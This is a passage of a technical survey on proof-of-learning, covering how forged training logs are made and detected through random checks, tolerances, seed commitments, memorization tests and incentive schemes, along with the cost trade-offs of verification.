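Random checks are therefore very effective against the blindfold attack, in which almost the whole log is invented. In the experiment with $Q = 5$, one extra check outside the five largest updates would have exposed the forgery, because every other update was invalid. Random checks are almost useless against a single jump, but top-Q checking finds it unless the forger includes enough larger real updates to keep it out of the top Q. Using both methods guards against both attacks and takes little more computation than either method alone. Some later systems, including that of Xia and colleagues, combine them.

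Random checks also increase the computation needed to forge a log. To have even a 5 percent chance of passing 200 of them, the forger must keep the share of invalid steps below about 1.5 percent. The other steps have to be real training, so forging a log as long as the original would take nearly as much computation as honest training, though forging a shorter one would take less.

*SciCheck* tested the formula on three kinds of small network. The forger skipped the last part of the training, and the verifier replayed ten random segments of each training record. When the forger skipped 10 percent of the training, the predicted rate of escaping detection was at most 35 percent, and he escaped in 31 to 49 percent of runs, depending on the network. When he skipped 30 percent, the predicted rate was 3 percent, and he escaped in 2 to 4 percent of runs. The 49 percent figure comes from only 45 runs.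 He escaped in 22 of them, and in 21 of those, none of the ten segments came from the skipped part.

### Unreliable checks and predictable choices

The formula counts a forgery as detected as soon as the verifier picks an invalid update, which is correct only if the replay always exposes it. If the replay exposes an invalid update with probability $\kappa$, her chance falls to

$$P = 1 - (1 - \kappa f)^m$$

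*SEDULity* (2025), which proposes a blockchain that rewards participants for training models, includes such a factor in its analysis. The factor equals 1 in the basic protocol and 1/2 in a variant. At $\kappa = 1/2$, a verifier needs 59 checks instead of 29 to have a 95 percent chance of catching a log that is 10 percent fabricated.

With a fixed tolerance, $\kappa$ can be zero. The tiny interpolated steps of the infinitesimal update attack pass even when the verifier replays them, so no number of random checks would find them. The remaining escape in the *SciCheck* experiment was a less extreme failure. The verifier did pick a forged segment, but the forger had computed 35 of its 50 steps, which brought the error down to 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65.

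While the forger can still change the log, he must also be unable to predict which updates the verifier will check. Otherwise he can make those updates valid and invent the others, as he does under top-Q checking. The detection bounds in *Training Witnesses* and *ReplayAudit* therefore apply only to samples drawn after the trainer has committed to the full record. A verifier in the 2021 protocol could easily meet this condition, because the prover publishes a signed log before verification begins.

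Keeping the trainer from predicting which steps will be checked is harder if checking starts during training. To save storage, the design in *SciCheck* has the trainer commit to one epoch at a time, then reveals which segments of that epoch the verifier will check. Because the total number of checks is fixed, a trainer who has seen the last one knows that the rest of the run won't be checked and can fabricate it. *SciCheck* suggests selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the trainer can't use past selections to predict later ones.

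The formula gives the chance of catching a single forged submission. A log with one-tenth of its steps invented passes 29 checks about 4.7 percent of the time. If the verifier draws new checks for every submission and doesn't penalize failed attempts, the forger will succeed after about 21 attempts on average.

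## Whether a fully valid log can be made cheaply

Every forgery that has worked against proof-of-learning contains updates that honest training could not have produced. A stochastic spoof would reach the stolen weights through valid steps only, so even a verifier who replayed the whole log would find nothing wrong. Nobody has published a way to make such a log with less computation than training takes, or proved that none exists.

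### The cheapness assumption

Fang and colleagues stated the question formally. Let $A$ be the set of valid logs that end at the stolen weights $W_T$, let $C$ be the cost of a log, and let $E$ be the average cost of the logs in $A$ that honest training produces. A forging algorithm $F$ takes the dataset $D$ and the weights $W_T$ and returns a log in $A$. The cheapness assumption is that every such algorithm satisfies

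$$\mathbb{E}[C(F(D, W_T))] \ge E$$

An algorithm is $c$-cheap, for some $c$ below 1, if its expected computation is less than $cE$, where $E$ is the average computation for honest training. A 0.5-cheap algorithm would forge logs with less than half that average. The assumption covers every possible method, whereas the 2021 conjecture covered only numerically inverting training steps.

Fang and colleagues define $C$ as a function of the log, so each log has exactly one amount of computation assigned to it. This works for a forger who saves computation by producing a shorter log, but not for one who finds a shortcut to a log of ordinary length, because honest training could have produced the same log with the full amount of computation. They presumably mean $C$ to measure the computation the forger actually uses, but their two lemmas about algorithms that use little computation work only if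 $C$ depends on the log alone.

The stability lemma is that a cheap algorithm mostly produces logs that honest training rarely produces. It rests on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its average:

1. At least two thirds of the time, the forger's cost is within $a = \sqrt{3\,\mathrm{Var}(C(F))}$ of its own average, and therefore below $cE + a$.
2. An honest log costs $E$ on average, so one this cheap lies at least $(1-c)E - a$ below the average.
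3. If that difference is positive, the share of honest logs this cheap is at most

$$\zeta = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{\big((1-c)E - a\big)^2}$$

Suppose that the cost of honest training has a standard deviation of 10 percent of its mean, and that the forger always spends half the mean. Then $a = 0$ and $\zeta = 0.01/0.25 = 0.04$, so honest training produces logs this cheap at most 4 percent of the time. (Fang and colleagues print $+a$ in the denominator, which appears to be a sign error. If the forger's cost also had a standard deviation of 10 percent of the honest mean, their formula would give 2 percent and the corrected one 9 percent.)

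Fang and colleagues suggest that a verifier might use this property to detect forgeries. In practice she could be suspicious of unusually short logs, but that would not help against a forger whose logs are of normal length. The lemma describes what the output of a low-compute forgery algorithm would be like if one existed, but it is not evidence for or against its existence.

The query lemma concerns somebody who keeps drawing honest logs that end at $W_T$ until one happens to cost less than $cE$. Each draw succeeds with probability at most

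$$P = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{(1-c)^2E^2}$$

which is again 4 percent in the example. According to the lemma, he needs at least $\log(1/3)/\log(1-P)$ draws, or about 27, with probability two thirds. But the chance that 27 draws all fail could be as low as one third ($0.96^{27}$). For a probability of two thirds the formula should contain $\log(2/3)$, which gives about 10 draws.

Even 10 draws would take 10 complete training runs, so a forger can't save computation by repeating honest training until he gets lucky. This limit doesn't apply to a forger who uses the stolen weights to guide his search. Fang and colleagues present the lemmas as a first step and leave open whether efficient algorithms exist.

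### Attempts to reach known weights by valid steps

They also tried to build stochastic spoofs, and first considered whether a second honest run might reach the same weights by chance. The independent ResNet-20 models in their reference-distance test ended about 71 apart, more than the length of either weight vector (about 55), and ResNet-50 models on CIFAR-100 ended 58 apart. The distances varied little (a standard deviation of about 0.2), so no two of these runs ended close together. A forger therefore has to use the stolen weights to steer training.

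An attacker could try to steer training toward the stolen weights by choosing which examples the model sees and when. For each example in the training set, Fang and colleagues took one training step on that example alone, starting from a freshly initialised model. None of these steps moved the model closer to the stolen weights. The result was the same for models that had already trained for up to 200 epochs, with the stolen model supplying the labels, and it held for both ResNet-20 and ResNet-50.

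A batch can bring the model closer to the stolen weights even if each of its examples alone would take it further away. Suppose that the stolen weights lie 10 units straight ahead, and that one example would move the model 0.1 forward and 2 to the left, and another 0.1 forward and 2 to the right. Either step alone would end 10.1 units from the stolen weights. A batch's update is the average of its examples' updates, so a batch containing both moves the model 0.1 straight ahead, to a distance of 9.9. Fang and colleagues conclude from this averaging that no choice of training data could bring the model closer, but that follows only if the steps are so small that the sideways movement makes no difference. A valid path also doesn't have to get closer at every step.

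The experiment is still discouraging for a forger. If many examples pointed clearly towards the stolen weights, some would probably have appeared in the experiment.

Fang and colleagues then let the forger invent his data. He needs a dataset $\hat{D}$ on which ordinary training ends at the stolen weights:

$$\hat{D}^* = \arg\min_{\hat{D}} \Big\| W_T - \arg\min_{\hat{W}} \mathcal{L}(\hat{W}, \hat{D}) \Big\|$$

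The inner minimisation is a training run, so solving the problem directly would mean training a model for every candidate dataset. The researchers instead alternated between adjusting the data to reduce the distance to $W_T$ and training the model on the adjusted data. Often, when the distance fell, the training loss rose, and vice versa. They regard this as a sign, but not proof, that the two goals may be incompatible.

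In a third attempt, the forger also controls the optimizer, which the threat model does not allow. The method imitates regularized nonlinear acceleration, a technique that speeds up optimization by extrapolating from recent weights. The forger trains for a few steps, records the updates, and combines them using whatever coefficients bring the weights closest to $W_T$. The forger then claims that a custom optimizer chose the coefficients.

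This worked better than the other two. With ten such combinations per epoch, ResNet-20 moved steadily towards the stolen weights, but it was still well short of them after as much computation as 200 epochs of honest training. One likely obstacle is that even 78,000 recorded updates can span at most 78,000 of the 270,000 dimensions, so there is no reason to expect a combination of them to reach a given point exactly.

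Fang and colleagues conclude from these failures that no computationally efficient algorithm for deep networks currently exists, but they accept that other attacks might succeed. The evidence covers two architectures and three fairly simple ways of steering. As in 2021, failed attempts do not rule out untried methods. To rule those out, researchers would need to know whether one minimum of a deep network's loss contains any useful information about the paths that lead to it.

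### Why convex models differ

The problem changes for models whose loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, as in some simple regression models. For example, if a model has one weight $w$ and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$, each step with a learning rate of 0.5 halves the distance between $w$ and 3. A run from 11 goes through 7, 5 and 4, and a run from −5 goes through −1, 1 and 2, so both approach 3.

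Anyone who trains such a model to convergence on the same data will therefore reach the owner's weights without stealing them, and will have a valid log that ends at those weights. This second log is not a spoof if it took as much computation as the owner's, but it means that the logs can't be used to decide who owns the model, except by comparing their dates. Fang and colleagues limited their experiments to deep networks for this reason, and because convex models take less computation to train and are less likely to be stolen.

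### Replacing the data in a real log

In data forging, a model's owner keeps every checkpoint in his log and changes only the record of which data produced them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues introduced the idea in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Machine unlearning is the removal of a person's data from a trained model, which privacy law may require. The dependable method is to retrain without the data, and an owner might offer a proof-of-learning log as evidence that he has done so. If he can replace every batch that contained the person's data with one that gives nearly the same update, he can produce such a log without retraining.

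A model thief cannot do this, because he has only the final weights. The owner has a complete sequence of genuine checkpoints and has to disguise only the few steps that used the deleted example, one per epoch. For that reason Thudi and colleagues said that they were not proposing an attack on proof-of-learning. (An owner who has already published hashes of his batches cannot quietly exchange them either.)

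Their method is a random search. For each step that used the deleted example, the forger draws $M$ batches without it, computes the update each would give, and keeps the batch whose update lands closest to the next checkpoint. Removing $\mu$ examples from a run of $N$ epochs takes about $\mu N M$ gradient computations. For a run like ResNet-20's, with 200 epochs and 100 candidates per step, removing one example takes 20,000 gradient computations, compared with 78,000 for retraining. Removing four would take 80,000, slightly more than retraining.

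The search works best with large batches, because the average over a large batch is always close to the average over all the data, and any batch can then stand in for any other. Thudi and colleagues made this precise with a theorem. Let $\sigma^2$ be the total variance of the update from a single example, $b$ the batch size and $n$ the number of candidate batches. If $q = \sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$, then at least one candidate gives an update within $2\varepsilon$ of the original with probability at least

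$$(1 - q)(1 - q^n)$$

This guaranteed probability approaches 1 as the batches grow, however small $\varepsilon$ is, but it can be very low at realistic batch sizes. With $q = 0.1$, it is about 90 percent for one step but $0.9^{200}$, less than one in a billion, for 200 steps. To reach 99 percent over 200 steps, the forger would need batches about 2,000 times larger.

The experiments favored the forger more than the theorem did. On LeNet-5, with batches of 1,000 handwritten digits, the search found replacements with an error of about $10^{-6}$. When Thudi and colleagues drew all the replacements from a subset of 1,000 digits, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$.

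*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how a model's owner can use data forging to deny the results of membership inference, a statistical test for whether a model's training data included a particular record. The owner produces a log in which the record never appears. Reusing forged batches for many different records cut the computation by a factor of about 1,000. The method produced acceptable logs for at least 98.8 percent of the records in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and 87.8 percent of those in CIFAR-10. It failed for unusual records, which have no close substitute, so people with unusual data may be the best protected against this kind of denial.

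### How much error the verifier allows

These results depend on the verifier accepting small errors. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) allowed no error and reached the opposite conclusion. It derived conditions under which no other set of examples could have given exactly the same update. These conditions held at every checkpoint sampled, including some that the earlier method would have classed as forgeable. Baluta compares the difficulty of forging an exact update to that of finding two inputs with the same hash.

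A verifier can demand zero error only if she has the original software, hardware and random seeds. Baluta and colleagues defend the strict definition by showing that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably. This growth matters if the verifier retrains the model from the beginning with the forged data, but much less in proof-of-learning, because she restarts from a logged checkpoint each time and the forged log contains the genuine checkpoints. With an interval of one step, errors cannot accumulate.

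Suliman and colleagues took a position between the two. They argue that a sensible verifier sets the tolerance at the largest error she observes when replaying honest steps, and they compared that error with the errors of existing forging methods. They replayed each honest log ten times, with batches of 50 to 2,000 examples. Batch size and model size made little difference to the honest error, but the number format made a large one:

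| Number format | Largest honest error, by network | Forging error, whole batch replaced | Forging error, one example replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$ | at least 10,000 times larger | 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| 16-bit (float16) | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | at least 10,000 times larger | varied widely |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ to $6 \times 10^{-4}$ | about 100 times larger | about equal, or 10 times larger |

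For the last column, they replaced one example in 2,000 for the 32-bit format and one in 100 for the others. The forger's success in this case depends mainly on how well the model already handles the deleted example. If the example's loss is low, it has little influence on the update and he can easily find a substitute. Early in training, its loss is often high, and existing methods find no matching substitute. He has to forge those early steps too, because the example appears in every epoch.

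This is strong evidence that current methods fail against a well-calibrated verifier who checks the forged steps, but she may not check them. In the test Suliman and colleagues define, she picks a step and the forger has to replace the batch at that step. In a real log of 78,000 steps, an owner who hides one example over 200 epochs forges only 200 steps. If the verifier replays 200 steps at random, she has only about a 40 percent chance of including a forged one. Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that proving what data a model was trained on requires recomputing every step.

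Calibrating the tolerance is also difficult. For LeNet, the honest error was about $10^{-8}$ when the same type of GPU made and replayed the log, but $10^{-6}$ between a Tesla V100 and an RTX 4090 in deterministic mode. A verifier who had calibrated only on her own RTX 4090 would reject an honest owner with a V100. If she raised the tolerance a hundredfold to accept his log, some single-example forgeries would also pass.

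The 2021 protocol allows much more error than this. Its largest honest error for single steps of ResNet-20 is about 0.07 in absolute terms. In one of Suliman and colleagues' comparisons, existing forging methods had an error of roughly 0.01. The networks and learning rates differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a tolerance of 0.07 would probably let many forged batches through. Thudi and colleagues reported a far smaller forging error, $10^{-6}$, and the difference in batch size and network may not explain all of the gap between that and 0.01.

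### Batches with exactly the same gradient

A forger could avoid the question of tolerance by finding a different batch with exactly the same gradient. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which proposes a cryptographic system for verifying unlearning, calls this exact forgery, as opposed to approximate forgery, and notes that the replacement batch can differ in size from the original.

For a batch of one, Suliman and colleagues proved that exact forgery is impossible in fully connected networks with ordinary class labels. The gradient for the first layer's weights is the input multiplied by the gradient for that layer's biases. Anyone who has both can divide one by the other and recover the input, so two different inputs cannot share a gradient. (The argument needs an exception for inputs to which no neuron in the first layer responds. The bias gradients are then all zero and there is nothing to divide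 by.)

Larger batches leave more room. The forger can add a change $P$ to a batch of $b$ inputs, each with $d$ values, as long as the change affects neither the output of the first layer nor the gradient for its weights. If the first layer has $d_1$ neurons, the first condition gives $d_1 b$ linear equations and the second gives $d_1 d$. The change has $db$ unknown values, so infinitely many solutions exist whenever

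$$db > d_1(d + b)$$

Suliman and colleagues tried this with 32 images of handwritten digits, each 784 pixels, and a network with eight neurons in its hidden layer. That gives 25,088 unknowns and 6,528 equations. The forged batch reproduced the original update to within about $10^{-7}$, no more than ordinary rounding error. With 100 neurons, the forger would need at least 115 images in the batch.

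The solutions are lists of real numbers, however, whereas a digital image has whole-number pixel values. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a solution that is also a legitimate image, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that the search may be computationally infeasible even for simple linear models. A verifier who relies on this difficulty has to check that the logged data are in the permitted format.

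Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how much of the space of possible inputs would serve a forger. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$ on the gradient, they proved under fairly mild conditions that the volume of suitable inputs shrinks at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $r$ counts the directions in which changing the input hardly changes the gradient. For linear regression $r$ is 2. With 784 input values and a tolerance of 0.1, the factor is $0.1^{391}$, so a forger who drew inputs at random would never find one. Dixit and colleagues infer that he must use highly unusual data, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests.

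Inputs that occupy a small volume can still be easy to find and look ordinary. A forger searches for them deliberately, and can find them by solving the linear equations above if any real numbers are allowed. Thudi and colleagues also pointed out that two very similar examples give similar updates. A copy of the deleted picture with one pixel slightly changed would therefore often be a suitable replacement. No test of the overall distribution would detect it, although the person who asked for the deletion would recognise it if she saw it.

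Even with exact forgery, a thief would still lack the checkpoints and would have to invent a path to the stolen weights in which each update could come from a legitimate batch. Suliman and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can construct a second log for the same model, with different checkpoints and honest updates of ordinary size.

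## Repairs that commit the prover in advance, 2021–2025

In every successful forgery so far, the forger already has the stolen weights when he writes his log, and he chooses the data, settings or starting weights to suit them. Several repairs take away this freedom by making the prover publish part of his log early or derive these choices from a number he cannot control.

### Hashes and timestamps

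The 2021 protocol already includes the simplest repair of this kind. The prover publishes hashes of his training data before the verifier chooses which updates to replay, so he cannot invent data afterwards to fit those updates. But a hash does not show that anybody trained on the data, and both the small-gradient attack and the infinitesimal update attack produce logs with valid hashes.

Timestamps show which of two logs was published first. This usually favors the owner, but it favors the thief if he gets the weights and publishes a log before the owner does. Suppose a company finishes training on 10 March and plans to publish its log on 20 March. On 12 March an employee copies the final weights, and the next day he publishes a log forged with the infinitesimal update attack, which needs no training. A verifier with a fixed tolerance accepts both logs, and if she then decides by date, she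 awards the model to the thief.

The company could have avoided this by publishing a hash of each checkpoint as soon as it existed. Most of its hashes would then date from before 10 March, when there were no final weights to steal. The thief could not have matched those dates, because he needed the final weights to calculate his interpolated checkpoints.

*PoLO* (2025) builds a similar commitment into the model itself by adding a chain of watermarks (patterns that the owner can later detect) during training. By its measurements, forging a proof takes 1.1 to 4 times the resources of producing one honestly. The lower figure leaves a margin of only 10 percent, which a slightly better forging method could eliminate.

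Other systems only record who registered a model first. In *PK-PoMLO* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2026), the owner signs a hash of the model and puts it on a blockchain with a timestamp. The employee in the example could have registered the model this way on 12 March.

Fang and colleagues consider commitments promising, but expect that using a commitment to a dataset to establish who was first will need particular care. Many models train on public data, and anyone can publish a hash of that data.

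### Settings that the prover does not choose

In their 2022 blog post, Fang and colleagues describe a more basic weakness. The verifier replays training with the settings the prover reports and cannot tell whether they are real. One remedy is for the verifier to set the checkpoint interval, $k$, herself, but a short interval does not stop the infinitesimal update attack.

She could also prescribe the learning-rate schedule. This would rule out the near-zero rate that the infinitesimal update attack depends on, but it would do little against the small-gradient and blindfold top-Q attacks.

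Such rules suit outsourced training, where the model's owner decides the settings before the work begins. In an ownership dispute, the verifier arrives after training has finished, so the rules would have to come from a law or standard that trainers had already followed. A short checkpointing interval also takes a lot of storage.

Choi and colleagues suggest a way around the storage problem but leave it for future work. The verifier picks one long interval, and the prover reruns it and saves more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this with the new checkpoints until the remaining interval is short enough for the verifier to replay.

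### Starting weights and batch order from a seed

Choi and colleagues also designed a way to fix the starting weights and the batch order. Their protocol is for auditors who want to know what data went into a model. A developer with something to hide may be willing to use more compute on a forgery than on training, so Choi and colleagues aim to stop any computationally feasible forgery, not just those that take less compute than training.

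The prover hashes every training example, $d_1$ to $d_a$, joins the hashes together and hashes the result:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big)$$

Here $H$ is a public hash function, $\circ$ joins two strings, and $r$ is a 32-bit number that the prover picks, so that he can train on the same data more than once. The result, $s$, is the seed for two public random-number generators. One produces the starting weights and the other produces the order of the examples. The last examples in that order form a validation set, which the prover leaves out of training. The verifier can recompute all of this from the hashes.

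The seed replaces Jia and colleagues' statistical test of the starting weights. A forger could pass that test with sorted random values, but with a seed he can only try the roughly 4.3 billion values of $r$. In 270,000 dimensions, nearly all random starts are about equally far from the stolen weights. If all the starting values come from the same distribution, the best of 4.3 billion starts is less than 1 percent closer to those weights than the average start.

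The seed also disrupts attacks that alter the data. In the small-gradient attack, the forger tailors each picture to the checkpoint at which the verifier will use it. But changing a single pixel changes the picture's hash, and therefore the seed, the starting weights and the order of all the pictures. The altered picture will probably end up in a different batch, at a checkpoint it was not made for.

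Choi and colleagues accept that the seed would not stop a forger whose data gave the desired gradient at any model weights, but they know of no way to make such data. They did not test the seed against the data-altering attacks, so this part of their defense is supported only by argument. The seed by itself also does not stop the infinitesimal update attack, which works from any starting weights and with any data.

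A certified start might also make it harder to produce a stochastic spoof, in which every update is valid. Choi and colleagues give an informal argument based on symmetry:

1. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes. A layer of 100 neurons has 100!, or about $10^{158}$, equivalent arrangements.
2. Common methods of choosing random starting weights make all these arrangements equally likely.
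3. Training preserves the arrangement, so rearranging the start rearranges the final weights in the same way.
4. If the rearranged final models all lie far apart, a random start has almost no chance of leading to one particular model.

The last step depends on a condition that does not always hold. For example, some networks always converge to weights of zero, so rearranging the weights changes nothing. Choi and colleagues do not establish when the condition holds. The argument also covers only a forger who fixes the data and tries one random start after another, so it does not rule out a cleverer search. But it supports the view that nobody will reach stolen weights by luck.

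The method requires the prover to have the data before training starts. If the data arrive in large batches, the prover can make a new seed for each batch. This is not possible in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during training.

### Testing whether the model has just seen the data

The verifier must also check that the prover actually used the order the seed prescribes. Replaying the whole run would take too much computation, so Choi and colleagues use the effect that exposed their interpolated checkpoints, a language model's slight advantage on text it has just seen. They define the memorization of an example $d$ at weights $W$ as

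$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on the validation set} - \text{loss on } d$$

and look at how much it rises from one checkpoint to the next. For text from the latest stretch of training, the rise should usually be larger than the median over all the training text. If the prover used a different order, about half the examples would exceed the median by chance. Suppose that 60 of 100 examples do. Chance alone would produce a result at least this high about 3 percent of the time. With 600 of 1,000, the probability is less than one in a billion. The verifier can combine a few examples from each checkpoint into one large sample.

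This test can identify the stretch of training in which an example was used, but not the exact batch, so the prover has to save at least two checkpoints per epoch.

A related test estimates how much of the claimed data the prover skipped. The verifier finds the level below which the lowest 10 percent of validation examples lie, ranked by their rise in memorization. Few examples that the model has just trained on should fall below it, but skipped examples behave like validation examples, so about 10 percent of them should. If the prover skipped a fraction $\kappa$ of the data, then

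$$\frac{\text{share of claimed examples below the level}}{0.10} \ge \kappa$$

If 0.5 percent of the claimed examples fall below the level, the prover skipped at most about 5 percent of them. If 5 percent fall below it, he may have skipped up to half. The verifier can use a high percentage to decide which intervals to replay, but it does not prove that the prover cheated.

Choi and colleagues tested these ideas on a GPT-2 model, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. They made versions in which the prover skipped 5, 50 or 95 percent of the data in an interval. With only 1 percent of the data, the test consistently distinguished honest intervals from all of these. It also gave useful limits for the models with 410 million and 1 billion weights from Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints and data order. For the Pythia model with 70 million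 weights, the limit was too loose to be very useful.

They also spliced two GPT-2 runs together after the ninth checkpoint and found that the verifier can detect the splice without replaying any training. In an honest run, a model still predicts text from several earlier stretches of training slightly better than new text. In the spliced log, checkpoints after the join lacked this advantage on text from before it.

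In an experiment on the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, the checkpoints between the 67th and the 80th were replaced with points on a straight line between those two. The replacements failed the memorization test, as the interpolated GPT-2 checkpoints had.

The tests take about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training run, not counting any replay. At each checkpoint the verifier measures the loss on four samples, each 1 percent of the size of the interval's data. Measuring a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so the total is 4 × 0.01 / 3 of the training run.

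The memorization test can show that a model trained on the declared text, but not that it trained on nothing else. The verifier has to replay training to find undeclared data, and she may miss a small addition confined to a few intervals. The memorization effect also weakens near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, although it was still clear in the last checkpoints of the largest model. All the experiments used language models. Image classifiers such as ResNet-20 train on the same images for hundreds of epochs, and Choi and colleagues say the tests may need adjusting for such models.

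### Making cheating unprofitable

A thief who has the training data can also compute a valid seed from them, because the seed does not depend on who he is. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, tie the seed to the prover's identity:

$$s = H(\text{previous block},\ \text{prover's identity})$$

The scheme was designed for a blockchain that pays people to train models. A block is a batch of records added to the chain, and nobody can predict its contents. The prover therefore cannot submit a model he trained before the task began. He also cannot submit a rival's model, because the rival had a different seed.

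The prover divides the run into $T$ stages and publishes a hash of the weights after each one. The verifier then picks $m$ stages at random, obtains the weights from before and after each, and reruns the training for those stages. Her random choice defeats the blindfold top-Q attack. She also requires the result to match exactly, so the small invented updates in the infinitesimal update attack would fail whenever she checked one.

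This relies on exact replay. Zhao and colleagues write that their seeds replace the tolerance in the 2021 protocol, but the seeds fix only the choice of batches, which the 2021 log already records. The seeds do not remove rounding noise. In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues propose using high numerical precision and a very low tolerance for differences between machines. They ran their experiments on a single computer, so they did not test whether this would work.

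The scheme does not try to catch every cheat. Instead, it aims to make cheating less profitable than honest work. Let $R$ be the reward, $C_T$ the cost of honest training and $\rho$ the share of stages that the prover trains honestly. If he fails the check, he pays a penalty of $\gamma R$. When no other prover is competing for the reward, his expected profit is

$$u(\rho) = R\,Q(\rho) - \gamma R\,\big(1 - Q(\rho)\big) - \rho\, C_T$$

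where $Q(\rho)$ is his chance of passing. If each check of a false stage exposes it with probability $\kappa$, then

$$Q(\rho) \le (1 - \kappa + \kappa\rho)^m$$

This is the formula for random checking from the prover's side. The scheme is incentive-secure if full honesty always pays best:

$$u(\rho) < u(1) = R - C_T \quad \text{for every } \rho < 1$$

Suppose that training costs 100, the reward is 200 and there is no penalty. The expected profits are then:

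| Stages trained honestly | 1 check, $\kappa = 1$ | 10 checks, $\kappa = 1$ | 1 check, $\kappa = 1/2$ | 10 checks, $\kappa = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 99% | 99 | 82 | 100 | 91 |
| 90% | 90 | −20 | 100 | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | −50 | 100 | −39 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.2 |

A single check is enough to make honesty the prover's most profitable strategy if checks always expose the false stages they cover. If a check exposes only half of them, the prover facing a single check has the same expected profit however much he cheats.

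Zhao and colleagues proved that a certain number of checks is always sufficient. Without competition or a penalty, the condition is

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\kappa} \ln\frac{TR}{C_T}$$

provided that the reward is slightly more than the cost of training. For 1,000 stages and the prices above, this gives 16 checks at $\kappa = 1$ and 31 at $\kappa = 1/2$. The number grows slowly with the length of the run. For 10,000 stages and reliable checks it is only 20. With a penalty equal to the reward, one reliable check is enough, but the prover then has to deposit the money in advance. Competition can raise the number of checks, because a prover who skips work finishes sooner and is more likely to win the race for the reward.

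The value of 1/2 comes from a second part of the design, which deals with lazy verifiers. If nobody cheats, verifiers can save effort by approving every log without checking it, which makes cheating profitable again. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the prover train some stages with one of two alternative seeds, and they pay verifiers for identifying these stages and the seed used. A cheating prover can pass off a false stage as one of these stages, and then has an even chance of escaping detection when five honest verifiers vote on it.

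In experiments with runs of 1,000 stages on two image datasets, checking 50 stages took each verifier about 6 percent of the training time. Five verifiers would therefore take about 31 percent in total.

The guarantee assumes that provers care only about the reward and the cost of computation, but someone who wants to sabotage a model may be willing to risk the reward. At $\kappa = 1/2$, a prover who corrupts one stage in 1,000 passes 50 checks about 97.5 percent of the time. The bound that Zhao and colleagues give for such attackers guarantees a less than 1 percent chance of passing one verifier only when the prover corrupts about 184 stages or more. They suggest also checking for unusually large updates, but leave the details to later work.

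The assumption fits ownership disputes poorly. The inequality compares cheating with honest training for the same reward, but a thief who trained honestly would end up with a different model from the owner's.

### Recovering the data from the record

Chang and colleagues address ownership disputes directly and leave the training data out of the log. The prover submits his checkpoints and his training algorithm, the latter as a program the verifier can run but not easily inspect. The verifier then tries to construct data that could have produced the checkpoints. If the record is genuine, the data she constructs should reproduce the checkpoints and resemble real data, whereas a forged record should yield worse data or none.

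Their attacker is better informed than the one in the 2021 threat model. He has the final weights, the training data and all the settings, including the random seed, and wants to forge a record at less than the cost of training. Chang and colleagues make two assumptions about what he cannot do:

- He has no training algorithm that reaches the stolen weights at less than the honest cost, unless he builds those weights into the algorithm.
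- Finding data that make an algorithm produce a chosen update costs more than running the algorithm, unless it produces that update from any data.

They also exclude records with dishonest starting weights, arguing that statistical tests can detect them. But the sorted starting weights that Zhang and colleagues used in 2021 pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Chang and colleagues use.

This leaves two families of forgery. In algorithm manipulation, the forger uses genuine data with an altered training program. He may add a term to the loss that pulls the model towards the stolen weights, or set a near-zero learning rate, as the infinitesimal update attack does. Jia and colleagues had dismissed the first method because the forger would have to reveal the altered loss, but he can hide it inside a program. In data fabrication, the forger invents checkpoints for which he has no suitable data.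 He may interpolate them, or train on wrongly labeled examples to move backwards from the stolen weights towards a random start.

The theoretical case for the criterion is based on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Chang and colleagues argue that honest checkpoints reveal more about the training data than manipulated ones do. This is clearly true of the infinitesimal update attack, where the updates are almost the same whatever the data.

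The argument is weaker for the altered loss. Chang and colleagues assert that the pull towards the stolen weights makes the updates less varied. For a single step of gradient descent from known weights $W$, the update is

$$-\eta \nabla \hat{L}(W) - \eta a \nabla d(W, W_T)$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the pull. The second part does not depend on the data. It shifts every possible update by the same amount and leaves their entropy unchanged. The pull may reduce the variety over many steps, but the proof does not establish this.

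To apply the criterion, the verifier uses trajectory matching, a technique developed for compressing datasets:

1. She checks the format of the record and tests the starting weights.
2. She creates a small set of synthetic pictures. Starting from one of the prover's checkpoints, she trains on them with his program and measures how far the result lies from a later checkpoint. She adjusts the pictures to reduce this distance and repeats the process, 300 times in the experiments.
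3. She trains three new models on the finished pictures and measures their average accuracy on real test data.

If several people claim the model, she chooses the one whose record gives the highest accuracy.

Chang and colleagues tested the scheme with three networks on both CIFAR datasets, against seven forged records in each case. With the largest synthetic sets (500 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100), the honest record always won. The table gives the accuracy from the honest record divided by the accuracy from the forged one, so a ratio above 1 means that the verifier chooses correctly:

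| Forgery | Range of ratios |
|---|---|
| Altered loss that pulls towards the stolen weights | 1.07 to 1.54 |
| Infinitesimal update attack | 1.19 to 9.00 |
| Interpolated checkpoints | 1.43 to 10.8 |
| Training backwards on false labels | 1.19 to 4.37 |

The altered loss was the hardest to detect in nearly every setting, which fits the weakness in the theory. The 7 percent margin is small for an average of three models.

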